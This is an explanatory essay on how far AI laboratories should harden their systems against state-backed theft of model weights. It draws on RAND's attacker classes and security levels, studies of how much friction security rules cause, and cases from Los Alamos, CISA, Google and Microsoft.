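# Security hardening and operational disruption: how much to give up for protection against state attackers

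## State attackers, hardening and disruption

An AI laboratory that wants to keep a foreign intelligence service away from its most valuable files can put them behind an air gap, on a network with no connection to the internet. This removes the easiest route for a thief working from abroad, but it also slows the laboratory's own staff. Researchers have to walk to a guarded room to open files they used to open at their desks, software updates arrive on a disk after someone has checked them, and a job that ran across two sites may have to fit into one. An air gap is an example of hardening, which means changing systems, premises or working rules to make an attack less likely to succeed. Operational disruption is the output, speed or options that the organisation loses as a result.

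Whether a security measure is worth adopting depends on the attacker's capacity, the harm a breach would do, and the disruption the measure would cause. Capacity largely determines how probable a breach is under a given set of protections. Probability multiplied by harm gives the expected loss, which the laboratory accepts disruption to reduce. Even when the potential harm is the same, an air gap that would be excessive against a weak attacker can be the bare minimum against a strong one. Strong passwords and up-to-date software provide most of the protection needed against an amateur, with little disruption. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

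### What a state has that a criminal lacks

A state-level attacker is an intelligence service or military unit, or a group working for one, backed by a state's money, staff, time and legal powers. It differs from a criminal gang first in motive. A gang has to make money, so it goes elsewhere if breaking in costs more than the stolen data will fetch, and a company can protect itself reasonably well by being a less profitable target than its neighbours. An intelligence service may want particular files and no others, and it does not need to profit from them.

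Price is a poor measure of security for another reason. Analysts often rate a system by what an attack on it would cost, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a working attack on the Chrome browser. But RAND points out that a state has usually paid for such tools already. It keeps them in stock and uses them many times, so one more operation adds only a small cost.

States use mostly the same tools as criminals but have a larger supply of them. A good criminal group may find a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, while a state can hold a stockpile of them. Both bribe and blackmail employees, but a state can also train someone to apply for a job at the laboratory and then wait. It can tamper with equipment or software on its way to the victim, who then installs the compromised product. Its legal powers also let it intercept traffic on communication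 networks, shield its operatives from prosecution, and order companies and citizens within its reach to cooperate. RAND assumes in its analysis that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that a developer whose own government runs such operations at home will have a much harder time.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), each describing a system that can stop attacks in the class with the same number.

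| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching Security Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of OC2 |
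| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of OC4 |
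| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, with infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of OC5 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency can run both OC4 and OC5 attacks. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations could mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states want most. A laboratory that is no state's first priority can therefore still face a team of a hundred people. RAND also described protection as likely at SL4 but only plausible at SL5. It listed minimum measures for each level but said that the lists were not meant as a compliance standard.

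Behind the levels stands a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the theft of a model, in nine categories that run from unpatched software to military takeover. In most cases a weakness to just one of them can be enough. RAND interviewed 32 experts and, from the opinions they offered, estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company protected only to SL1. A selection shows where states pull away:

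| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Tampering with services and equipment the victim uses | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Access to zero-days at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
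| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

The estimate for a vector that attacks a particular defence assumes that the defence is in place. In the bottom row, then, a top-priority operation has better than even odds of gaining some useful digital access even with the air gap built, though not necessarily access to the files themselves. By these estimates, an air gap alone gives a good deal of protection against an ordinary state operation and much less against an exceptional one.

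Nine of the 38 vectors have the lowest score for every class up to OC3 and a higher score for at least one class of state operation. (RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.) Each score is the rounded centre of the experts' estimates, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. If the figures for states are wrong, they are probably too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, but it means that a count of known incidents will understate the threat.

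At the bottom of the scale, money and headcount are already becoming less useful as measures of an attacker's capability. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) reports that an AI agent solved each of a set of hacking exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND had earlier watched people struggle with the same exercises, even with AI help. The exercises did not test attacks on a defended company, but a single amateur with $1,000 can now attempt more than the 2024 definition allowed for.

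The vocabulary is still in use despite this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, takes both the term SL5 and the description of the attacker from RAND. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales unchanged and extends them from models to research ideas.

### Why the theft of a model is final

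The files at stake in most of this work are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, so the finished weights hold the result of all the computing power, data and research that went into them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to develop it. To use it, the thief needs only computers to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND estimated in 2024 that running costs were under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

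The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. The developer monitors customers who use the model over the internet and can close their accounts, but it can do neither when the thief runs the model on their own machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that anyone who holds the file can also fine-tune it, or train it further for their own purposes.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. According to RAND, most of the advanced, persistent intruders that security teams eventually find have been inside for years. Insiders can be just as hard to spot. US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, while secretly working for two companies based in China. The Cipher Brief's *How China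 Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023, nineteen months after they allegedly began. A federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files concerned chips and software rather than model weights. Weights are bulkier, running to terabytes for a frontier model, which helps the defender.

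A developer cannot undo the loss of a model's weights. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot disable a file on someone else's computer, and whoever holds the file can easily copy it again. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a leading model by 2024, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024. The stolen copy does become less valuable as newer models overtake it.

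Attackers can copy some of a model's capabilities without stealing its weights, by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). An air gap around the weights does not prevent distillation as long as the developer keeps selling access to the model's answers. Any estimate of what hardening protects must therefore exclude capabilities that would have leaked this way anyway.

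Hardening also matters more when a loss cannot be undone. The other parts of defence are detection (noticing an attack), recovery (restoring systems afterwards) and resilience (continuing to work during the attack). A hospital hit by ransomware can rely largely on recovery, because it needs its records back. A laboratory whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it has nothing to restore. Detection helps only if the alarm sounds before exfiltration (moving the data out of the network) is complete, and hardening can allow more time for this by slowing the transfer. A hypothetical two-terabyte file would need about 23 days to pass through a connection that the hardware limits to one megabyte per second. RAND's levels, including SL4, therefore list monitoring and incident response alongside hardening measures such as locks and encryption.

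### Three kinds of disruption

Making a change causes one-off disruption, such as a system being offline for a weekend or a team spending a quarter moving its data. The move can be quite basic. RAND's SL2 already requires that weights be stored only on servers, yet *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, says some are still on researchers' laptops.

Continuing disruption consists of overhead, such as the wages of guards and reviewers, and friction, the small delays and refusals that staff meet every working day. For example, a second person must approve a request, or a program must be tested and digitally signed before it can run.

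Forgone disruption is what the organisation gives up, such as projects it drops, people it cannot hire and customers it turns away. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, large transfers out of a weight enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the weights, must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites. A strict travel policy may put off a good candidate who never tells the laboratory why. Budgets don't record these losses, so an organisation that counts only invoices and staff hours will underestimate how much it gives up for security.

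A single measure can cause all three kinds of disruption. An air gap requires a migration to set up, makes every file that crosses it wait in a queue, and ends some projects.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the two lowest levels of protection for research ideas add little burden, the third brings noticeable constraints, and the fourth and fifth are likely to reshape how an organisation works. They expect the top two levels to be more disruptive for ideas than for weights, because restrictions must also cover conversations and what people know. Their twenty experts disagreed most about the measures that do the most harm to productivity and culture. The experts generally did not deny that strong security was needed or that it was a burden, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden for a given organisation.

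## What security restrictions cost in daily work

When a company trains its staff to spot fraudulent emails, the work time lost can cost more than the training material, but only the material comes with an invoice that someone has to approve. NTU (2025), a university in Singapore, cites estimates of between 45 US cents and $6 per employee per month for developing the material and the practice emails. For 10,000 employees, that is at most $720,000 a year. If each employee also spends three hours on the course, the company loses 30,000 hours of work, worth $1.5 million at an assumed $50 an hour.

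Companies undercount the friction that security rules cause mainly because the security team chooses the rules and other staff spend the time following them. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, reported that organisations still did not track how much effort their staff spent on security, and warned that managers may take a lack of complaints as proof that all is well. In the company they studied, some employees had complained and said that nobody seemed to notice.

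### Counting logins

Researchers have mostly measured friction at the login screen, where it is easiest to count. Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014), in *Authentication Diary Study*, asked employees of NIST, the US government's standards institute, to record every time they had to prove their identity in a 24-hour period, whether to use a computer, open a door or pass a guard. The 23 people who returned diaries recorded 528 events, an average of 23 each, ranging from 4 to 40. Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, analysed the same diaries and found that 48 of the events (9.1%) had gone wrong, half of them because of typing mistakes.

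Sasse and colleagues also estimated how long a login takes by adding up standard times for small actions, such as recalling a password or pressing a key. Entering a username and a password that met the rules took 10 seconds, or about 4 with a password manager, a program that stores passwords and fills them in. Even if all 23 daily events had taken the full 10 seconds, the logins themselves would have taken less than four minutes a day.

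In interviews, the same employees described much greater disruption. Their computers locked after 15 minutes without input, and one man said he almost had to set a timer in his head to remind himself to go back and type something. Some refused an office laptop because its encrypted disk needed an extra login, so when they travelled, their colleagues waited days for answers. Others put off working on ideas they had in the evening, because logging in from home meant fetching a device that displays a code. Sasse and colleagues cite research suggesting that switching tasks can impair concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes.

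The 23 participants were all volunteers at one agency, and people who hate passwords may have been more likely to volunteer. The study shows that such losses happen, but not how common they are. The count of events is probably too low, since seven of the 20 people who recorded events on the NIST site forgot to note the guard at the gate. Yet several participants had logged in less often than they expected, because the burden felt larger to them than the number of logins.

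Newer studies have used other methods. Prapty and Tsudik (2026), in *DuoLungo*, analysed a large set of login records for Duo, a widely used service that adds a second step to a login, and surveyed 57 users. They put the rate of login failures caused by an unfinished Duo step at 4.35%, though users also said Duo made their accounts feel safer. Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues, in *Case Study*, surveyed 182 employees of a German automotive supplier and found that the employees could recognise several forms of friction. *Case Study* lists lost concentration, stress and unwillingness to innovate among the ways this friction lowers productivity.

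Youssef (2025), in *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation*, tried to combine friction and risk into a single score. He tested it mainly on simulated logins by 1,200 imaginary users over 12 weeks, so the results depend heavily on his assumptions about user behavior. All of this work concerns ordinary office security. An air-gapped research network is likely to cause far more friction, and these figures can't be used to estimate how much.

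### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks of complying against the benefits, and that each person will put only a limited amount of effort into rules that do nothing for their own work. They called this amount the compliance budget. Every security task uses up some of it, and an employee who has used it up is no longer willing to comply.

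If this is right, the burden of a new rule depends on the rules already in force. Staff who log in four times a day may readily accept a two-minute check, but staff who log in 40 times may find it too much and stop following some other rule, possibly a more important one. A security team that judges each measure separately will miss this effect.

According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, *The Compliance Budget* also treats the costs staff perceive as more important than those that can be measured. This fits what NIST's employees said, and it suggests that a company can easily gain goodwill by abolishing a rule that staff hate, even if following the rule takes only seconds. Sasse and colleagues called the weariness they found at NIST "authentication fatigue", which is one form of a more general security fatigue.

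The budget has no unit, though, and 17 interviews can't show where the limit lies, so nobody can use it to calculate how many more rules a laboratory has room for.

### A minute a day for 180 million people

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley quantified the effort of following the security advice that banks and websites give to the public, such as checking web addresses for signs of phishing (luring people to a fake site to steal their passwords). Suppose a type of attack does harm *H* to each victim, and a piece of advice lowers the share of users who fall victim each year by Δ*p*. The advice is then worth Δ*p* × *H* per user per year. If the effort of following it is worth more than that, the advice does more harm than good.

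Security advice must take very little time to follow if it is to save users time overall. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Even advice that prevented every such attack would therefore have to take each user less than about one second a day.

Herley assumed that 180 million American adults were online and that their time was worth $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. One minute a day per user would then cost $15.9 billion a year. He estimated direct American losses from phishing at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user.

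Herley compares the full cost of the advice with only the direct losses. Banks also pay for support calls, and he estimates that Wells Fargo would spend $48 million if a tenth of its customers needed an employee to reset their password. But even if the true losses were ten times the direct ones, or $600 million, they would exceed the cost of the advice only if he had overvalued people's time by a factor of more than 25.

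The title refers to externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. Banks refunded most victims, so a customer who studied web addresses was mostly working to save the bank money. Similarly, an employee makes the effort to follow a security rule while the employer gets most of the benefit, so it can be sensible for the employee to skip a rule even when following it is well worth it for the company as a whole.

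Herley's inequality also applies to model weights, but it leads to a different conclusion. Suppose 500 people work with a model that cost $200 million to train, and a rule cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. Counting only the training cost as harm, the rule reduces expected loss by $2 million a year, or $4,000 per person. At $100 an hour, that would justify taking 10 minutes of each person's time every working day, about 600 times as much as the attack in Herley's example would.

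### How friction can lower security

Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed 118 employees of a large multinational company, in Britain and the United States, for about 50 minutes each. Although all of them knew that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, many broke security rules.

| What went wrong | Employees reporting it | One way round it |
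|---|---|---|
| Security blocked the main task | 53 | Asking the sender to disguise a file as another type |
| Security slowed the main task | 47 | Carrying data on an unencrypted memory stick |
| IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 | Using a colleague's login |
| Passwords were too hard to remember | 37 | Writing them down |
| Information was not available in time | 28 | Letting a colleague read one's email |

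Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the workarounds staff create when they think they cannot follow the official rule. These workarounds let staff do their work and seem safe enough to them. For example, one man who used an unencrypted USB stick deleted the files afterwards.

Working around a security restriction can weaken the defence it provides. Suppose an email filter blocks a document that an employee needs. The employee's manager will judge the work, so a colleague explains that the sender can get the document through by changing the file's extension, the letters after the dot that mark its type. (One interviewee said this was the first trick anyone taught him.) The team adopts the trick, and the manager tolerates it because the work gets done. The security team hears no complaints and may conclude that the filter is working. Meanwhile, the staff have learned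 to expect disguised files and open them, which makes it easier for an attacker to send them a malicious one.

Shared logins also put the wrong name in the access records. One interviewee described a new team member who used other people's logins for about four months and got his own access only when he was about to leave. If a file goes missing, investigators may question the wrong person, and an insider working for a state can claim that someone else used their login. Kirlappos and colleagues add that when rule-breaking is common, the signs of a real attack are hard to pick out. A state-level attacker can spend months watching a team and is well placed to learn which shortcuts it takes.

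The interviews recorded behaviour, not breaches, so they do not prove that the company would have been safer without the rules. A rule that half the staff obey may still stop more attacks than no rule. It makes security worse overall only if the workarounds it prompts let in more attacks than it stops. A company can also impose technical blocks, for example by disabling the ports for memory sticks. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that such blocks may prevent workarounds, but they expect staff to resent them. The blocked work then has to wait, or it does not get done.

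### Hardware security keys as a test case

Kirlappos and colleagues argue that a security control people cannot use does not protect anything. They therefore reject the view, which they attribute to many security experts, that usability is nice to have but security is important, so it is fine to ask staff for more effort. They say better design can remove much of the conflict between the two.

Hardware security keys give users better protection with less work. A key is a small device that plugs into a computer. When someone logs in, the website sends a random number, and the key signs it with a secret that belongs to that website's address. The user only has to touch the key. A fake site has a different address, so the key will not produce a signature that works on the real one. Herley complained that users had to learn to read web addresses from right to left and then learn new exceptions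 with every new trick. The key checks the address itself, so users don't have to.

Older devices, which generate codes, did much worse. Krol, Philippou and colleagues (2015), who studied 21 customers of British online banks, expected such devices to create extra work. NIST staff who used them to log in remotely had to enter a username, a PIN and a six-digit code that changed every minute, then a username and a password. If the code expired before they finished, they had to start again. Because the user types the code, a fake site can also capture it. Both kinds of device count as a second factor, but code generators add work, while the other kind can remove it.

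A good device is not enough, though. Some NIST employees logged in with a fingerprint, but the password behind it still expired every 90 days. Each time, they had to find the old password, change it, write the new one down and register the finger again. A laboratory that hands out security keys but keeps all its password rules will create the same kind of extra work.

Security keys also solve an unusually easy problem, because the effort of typing a password never kept attackers out. Other controls protect a system because they slow people down or stop them. If a second engineer has to approve each export of model weights, the wait is part of the protection, because someone has to read the request. A designer can shorten the wait or limit it to the few people who export weights, but cannot remove it. Hardening against state attackers relies on many such controls, so the success of security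 keys is weak evidence of how much friction good design could remove from hardening.

### What 20 minutes a day adds up to

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 engineers and its security rules take 20 minutes of each engineer's day. Together they lose about 333 hours a day, or 80,000 hours over a year of 240 working days. That is the full-time work of nearly 42 people at eight hours a day. The lost time costs about $8.3 million a year if the average salary is $200,000, and nearly $21 million if it is $500,000.

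The calculation may overstate the loss a little, because people answer email or read while they wait. But it also leaves out the time an engineer needs to refocus, which matters more if the 20 minutes come as ten interruptions, and the ideas that people never get round to trying.

The largest omission is delay to the whole project. Twenty minutes is about 4% of a working day, so a one-year project would finish about two weeks late if the losses fell evenly on all tasks, but they seldom do. For example, a project might have 30 steps that must happen in order, each needing an approval that takes one working day to arrive. If the engineer and the approver each spend 10 minutes on every request, the approvals use 10 hours of paid time, worth about $1,000 at the lower salary, yet the project finishes six working weeks late. To measure such delays, a laboratory would have to record how long each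 request waited and what other work it held up, because payroll records don't include this information.

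## Organisations that accepted disruption to keep states out

The director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of three American nuclear weapons research laboratories, suspended almost all work there on 16 July 2004. Nine days earlier, staff had reported two classified computer disks missing, which at a weapons laboratory may mean that a foreign intelligence service has them. The laboratory did not restart everything until the end of May 2005, and the resulting delays were hard to measure. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Employees had created inventory numbers for them and later falsified the records to hide the mistake.

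The disks were only part of the reason for the stand-down, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Two days before the stand-down began, a laser had partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory had also recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in a year.

Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities. Almost all of the 341 low-risk ones, such as office work and unclassified computing, resumed by mid-August. The 18 most hazardous, which included work with nuclear materials or classified disks, mostly resumed between October and February. Some critical work continued throughout under special supervision.

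The laboratory put the cost of the stand-down at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, put it at no more than $370 million. According to GAO, much of the gap came from how they counted staff costs when only high-risk work was still suspended. The laboratory counted the share of staff time normally spent on that work, while NNSA counted all staff time. In GAO's hypothetical example, a unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 10% of their time on high-risk work would lose $1,000 a day by the laboratory's method and $10,000 by NNSA's. NNSA also included more of the laboratory's overheads. GAO accepted neither figure, because nobody had recorded the hours that staff spent on the stand-down. The laboratory said that reconstructing just the hours since October 2004 would take another 16,000 hours of work and cost $1.6 million.

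Both estimates also leave out later consequences. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 planned neutron generators, at $75,000 each, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a component. Los Alamos also postponed the planned start of the second accelerator at an X-ray facility by six months, to March 2008. But managers told GAO that, despite ten months of disruption, almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, partly through overtime and partly by leaving less time to analyse test results.

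In return, the laboratory found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, 430 of which it had to fix before restarting work. It also destroyed about 15,000 of its 35,000 classified disks and drives and moved the rest into 20 central vaults, which left fewer items for a thief to take and fewer people handling them. But the laboratory could have made this kind of improvement without stopping work. Before the stand-down, it had already cut its stock from more than 80,000 to 35,000 by moving data onto secure networks. The stand-down also did not end the losses. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006.

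A narrower halt cost far less. A week after the suspension at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy told its other sites to stop only the work that used such disks until they had counted them. Almost all of the sites resumed within six weeks and reported total costs of $13.2 million, about a ninth of the lower estimate for Los Alamos alone. GAO could not verify the reports, and several sites claimed to have spent nothing, but the true total would have to be many times higher to match the cost at Los Alamos. The missing disks alone did not justify a wider stop at Los Alamos, though the laser accident may have, since counting disks does not make laser work safer.

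The government reimbursed the University of California, which ran the laboratory, for nearly all the costs of the stand-down and disputed only $14.3 million. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say* covers a hearing on the matter. Joe Barton, who chaired the committee, supported the stand-down but objected to taxpayers paying for it. An organisation has less reason to limit disruption when someone else pays for it.

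### Orders to disconnect

Governments can also order an organisation to remove one product and let the rest of its work continue. The US military did this with removable drives in 2008, and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, has since done it several times with products used by civilian federal agencies.

| Order | Threat | What had to go | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military, November 2008 | agent.btz, a worm that spread on flash drives and reached classified networks | Removable drives | Banned until February 2010, when limited use resumed |
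| CISA, December 2020 | A back door that Russian intelligence had hidden in updates to SolarWinds Orion, which monitors networks | Affected versions of Orion | By noon the next day |
| CISA, January 2024 | Attacks, suspected to come from China, on Ivanti gateways, which let staff log in from outside | Ivanti's Connect Secure and Policy Secure gateways | About 48 hours |
| CISA, September 2025 | Attacks on Cisco firewalls, which Cisco tied to an earlier state-backed campaign | Models whose support from Cisco ended by that month | Five days |

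The US military's 2008 ban on flash drives was the broadest and lasted about 15 months. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm that prompted the ban on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. Troops relied on such drives to carry maps and files between places with poor connections. The ban stopped them from doing this, but it also closed a route into networks with no internet connection. Military officials said in April 2009 that they had spent more than $100 million in six months repairing damage to their networks. That figure covered every kind of attack and fault, however, and left out the time troops lost by working without drives.

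CISA's Emergency Directive 21-01 ordered agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, which left them less able to monitor their networks just when they had to search them for intruders. The order came months after the attackers began distributing the back door in the spring, and disconnecting Orion could not recover what they had already copied. About 18,000 customers had installed an infected update, but the White House later counted only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers had gone on to exploit. Most customers who disconnected Orion were therefore removing a back door that nobody had used. Disconnecting was still sensible, because in December 2020 they could not tell whether the attackers had exploited their systems.

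CISA first tried a milder measure with Ivanti gateways, telling agencies on 19 January 2024 to apply a temporary fix and check the gateways for signs of an attack. Attackers found ways around both, and on 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the gateways. An agency could reconnect a gateway after wiping it, updating it, and replacing the certificates and passwords it had held.

None of the three CISA orders came with an estimate of its cost.

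### What Google changed after 2009

In 2009, attackers from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. They wanted to know where Google kept the source code for its login system and which engineers worked on it. They also tried to learn how companies managed the secret keys behind their logins, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board brought together US officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents.

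Google rebuilt much of its login system in response. An online service issues a token when someone logs in, a small piece of signed data proving the login took place. Google began recording as many tokens as possible in a database, so that it could reject a forged one even if its signature was valid. It also automated the replacement of signing keys where it could and protected these systems with hardware security keys.

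Google stopped treating its office network as safe. Employees in the office had to pass the same user and device checks as those working in a café. Google engineers Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described the change in *BeyondCorp* (2014). Before enforcing the new rules on a person's computer, Google ran them in a mode that only recorded what they would have blocked, so engineers could fix most of the problems before anyone's work stopped.

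The change took years of engineering, but much of the disruption came during the move. Afterwards, staff no longer needed a special connection to work from outside the office. The change may have improved Google's security while making daily work easier, as hardware security keys can. But few organisations have Google's engineers, so most would have to buy such a system or build a simpler one.

### Microsoft's old key

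Google later linked the group behind Operation Aurora to Storm-0558, the Chinese state-affiliated group that broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so it could make its own tokens and log in as other people. A separate flaw caused Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, to accept these tokens too, which gave the group access to essentially any account there.

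The group used it to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft could have made the key useless years earlier. Companies limit the damage from stolen keys by regularly replacing each key and refusing the old one, which is called rotation. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts but still did it by hand, and infrequently, for consumer accounts. It stopped rotating consumer keys altogether in 2021, after a major outage that it linked to the manual process. It had no system to warn anyone that a key was getting old, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

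This is the clearest case here of an organisation refusing disruption. Customers notice an outage at once, but an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. Microsoft could have extended the automatic system it already had, which would have been better than either outages or old keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the decision troubling and concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if rotation had been in place.

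Other organisations bore much of the disruption that followed. The US Commerce Department collected the devices of affected staff and suspended their mailboxes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering devices from victims, because Microsoft's initial advice had led it to suspect that the attackers were stealing tokens from phones. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, and still did not know the answer when the board reported.

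Cancelling the key worked quickly. Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had lost its easier route. Microsoft could stop further theft this way, but it could not undo the theft of emails already taken. An AI developer whose model weights are stolen has no equivalent of cancelling a key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board judged that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It had better evidence for this than hindsight, because it interviewed the other major American cloud companies and found that they had security controls that Microsoft lacked. At Amazon, for example, each signed request can authorise only one specific action, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it for anything else. At least one major provider was already using each of the practices that the board recommended, which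 makes it hard to argue that they were too disruptive for a company of Microsoft's size. The other providers might still have failed to keep Storm-0558 out, because an attacker blocked by one control may find another way in.

The board then advised Microsoft's leaders to consider giving new features lower priority across the company's cloud services and other products until security had improved substantially, so that feature work would not compete with security for resources. It also quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told staff to choose security over features, and concluded that the company had drifted away from that principle.

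### Thirty-four thousand engineers

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed that another state's hackers, whom the US government identifies as Russian foreign intelligence, had read some of its most sensitive corporate email. The hackers also accessed some of its source code.

In May 2024, a month after the board's report, chief executive Satya Nadella (2024), in *Prioritizing security above all else*, told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority. He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of releasing new features or supporting old systems. Ending support for old systems moves part of the disruption to customers, who have to replace software that still works for them.

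Microsoft then made security part of every employee's performance review, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. It also tied some of its top executives' pay to security goals, as Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says "Security is our No. 1 priority"* reports. These incentives give managers less reason to tolerate shortcuts such as disguised email attachments.

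By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work on security full-time for 11 months, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, which would have cost about $6.2 billion at an assumed $200,000 a year per engineer. In a February press release, Microsoft (2026) gave the figure as 35,000 engineers. Both figures come from the company and probably include maintenance it would have had to do anyway. They do not measure the disruption the new rules cause for everyone else.

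Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, lists what the company has restricted or removed so far:

- Logins that resist phishing now protect 99.97% of the combinations of users and devices at the company.
- Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources on its systems.
- It has shut down 1.4 million unused apps.
- It now prevents 83% of its software pipelines, the automated systems that build its programs, from fetching code packages from unapproved sources.

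These measures differ in how much they disrupt. Shutting down an unused app takes little work beyond confirming that nobody uses it, and a phishing-resistant login can be quicker than typing a password. Removing public access can break whatever relied on it, but engineers usually have to fix each break only once. The restriction on code packages is the most likely to keep disrupting work, because developers may have to wait for approval whenever they need a new package.

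Much of the programme remains unfinished. Thirty-two months after it was announced, three of its objectives had reached their target, three were close and 12 had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

It is less clear whether Microsoft followed the board's advice on features. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's claim to be running the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history because Microsoft never halted development of its core products, which it had done for its Trustworthy Computing programme 22 years earlier. The article also notes that Microsoft was rushing to add AI to its products at the time. Robert Joyce (2024), who sat on the board, is more positive in *Cyber Safety Review Board* and credits Microsoft with significant effort to clear out old, weak technology.

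Microsoft seems to have handled the trade-off mainly by assigning tens of thousands of engineers to security while it kept releasing products. It gave up the features those engineers could have built, but it avoided halting product work altogether. A laboratory with 500 engineers can't do this to nearly the same extent. If it moves 100 of them to security, it will probably have to drop a project.

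The published figures measure how many controls were put in place and cannot show how many intrusions those controls prevented. Even a small remaining gap can matter greatly to a patient attacker. Coverage of 99.97% across a million combinations of users and devices would leave 300 unprotected. Microsoft itself says the worst failures usually come from several gaps that an attacker can link together.

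### Why organisations act late

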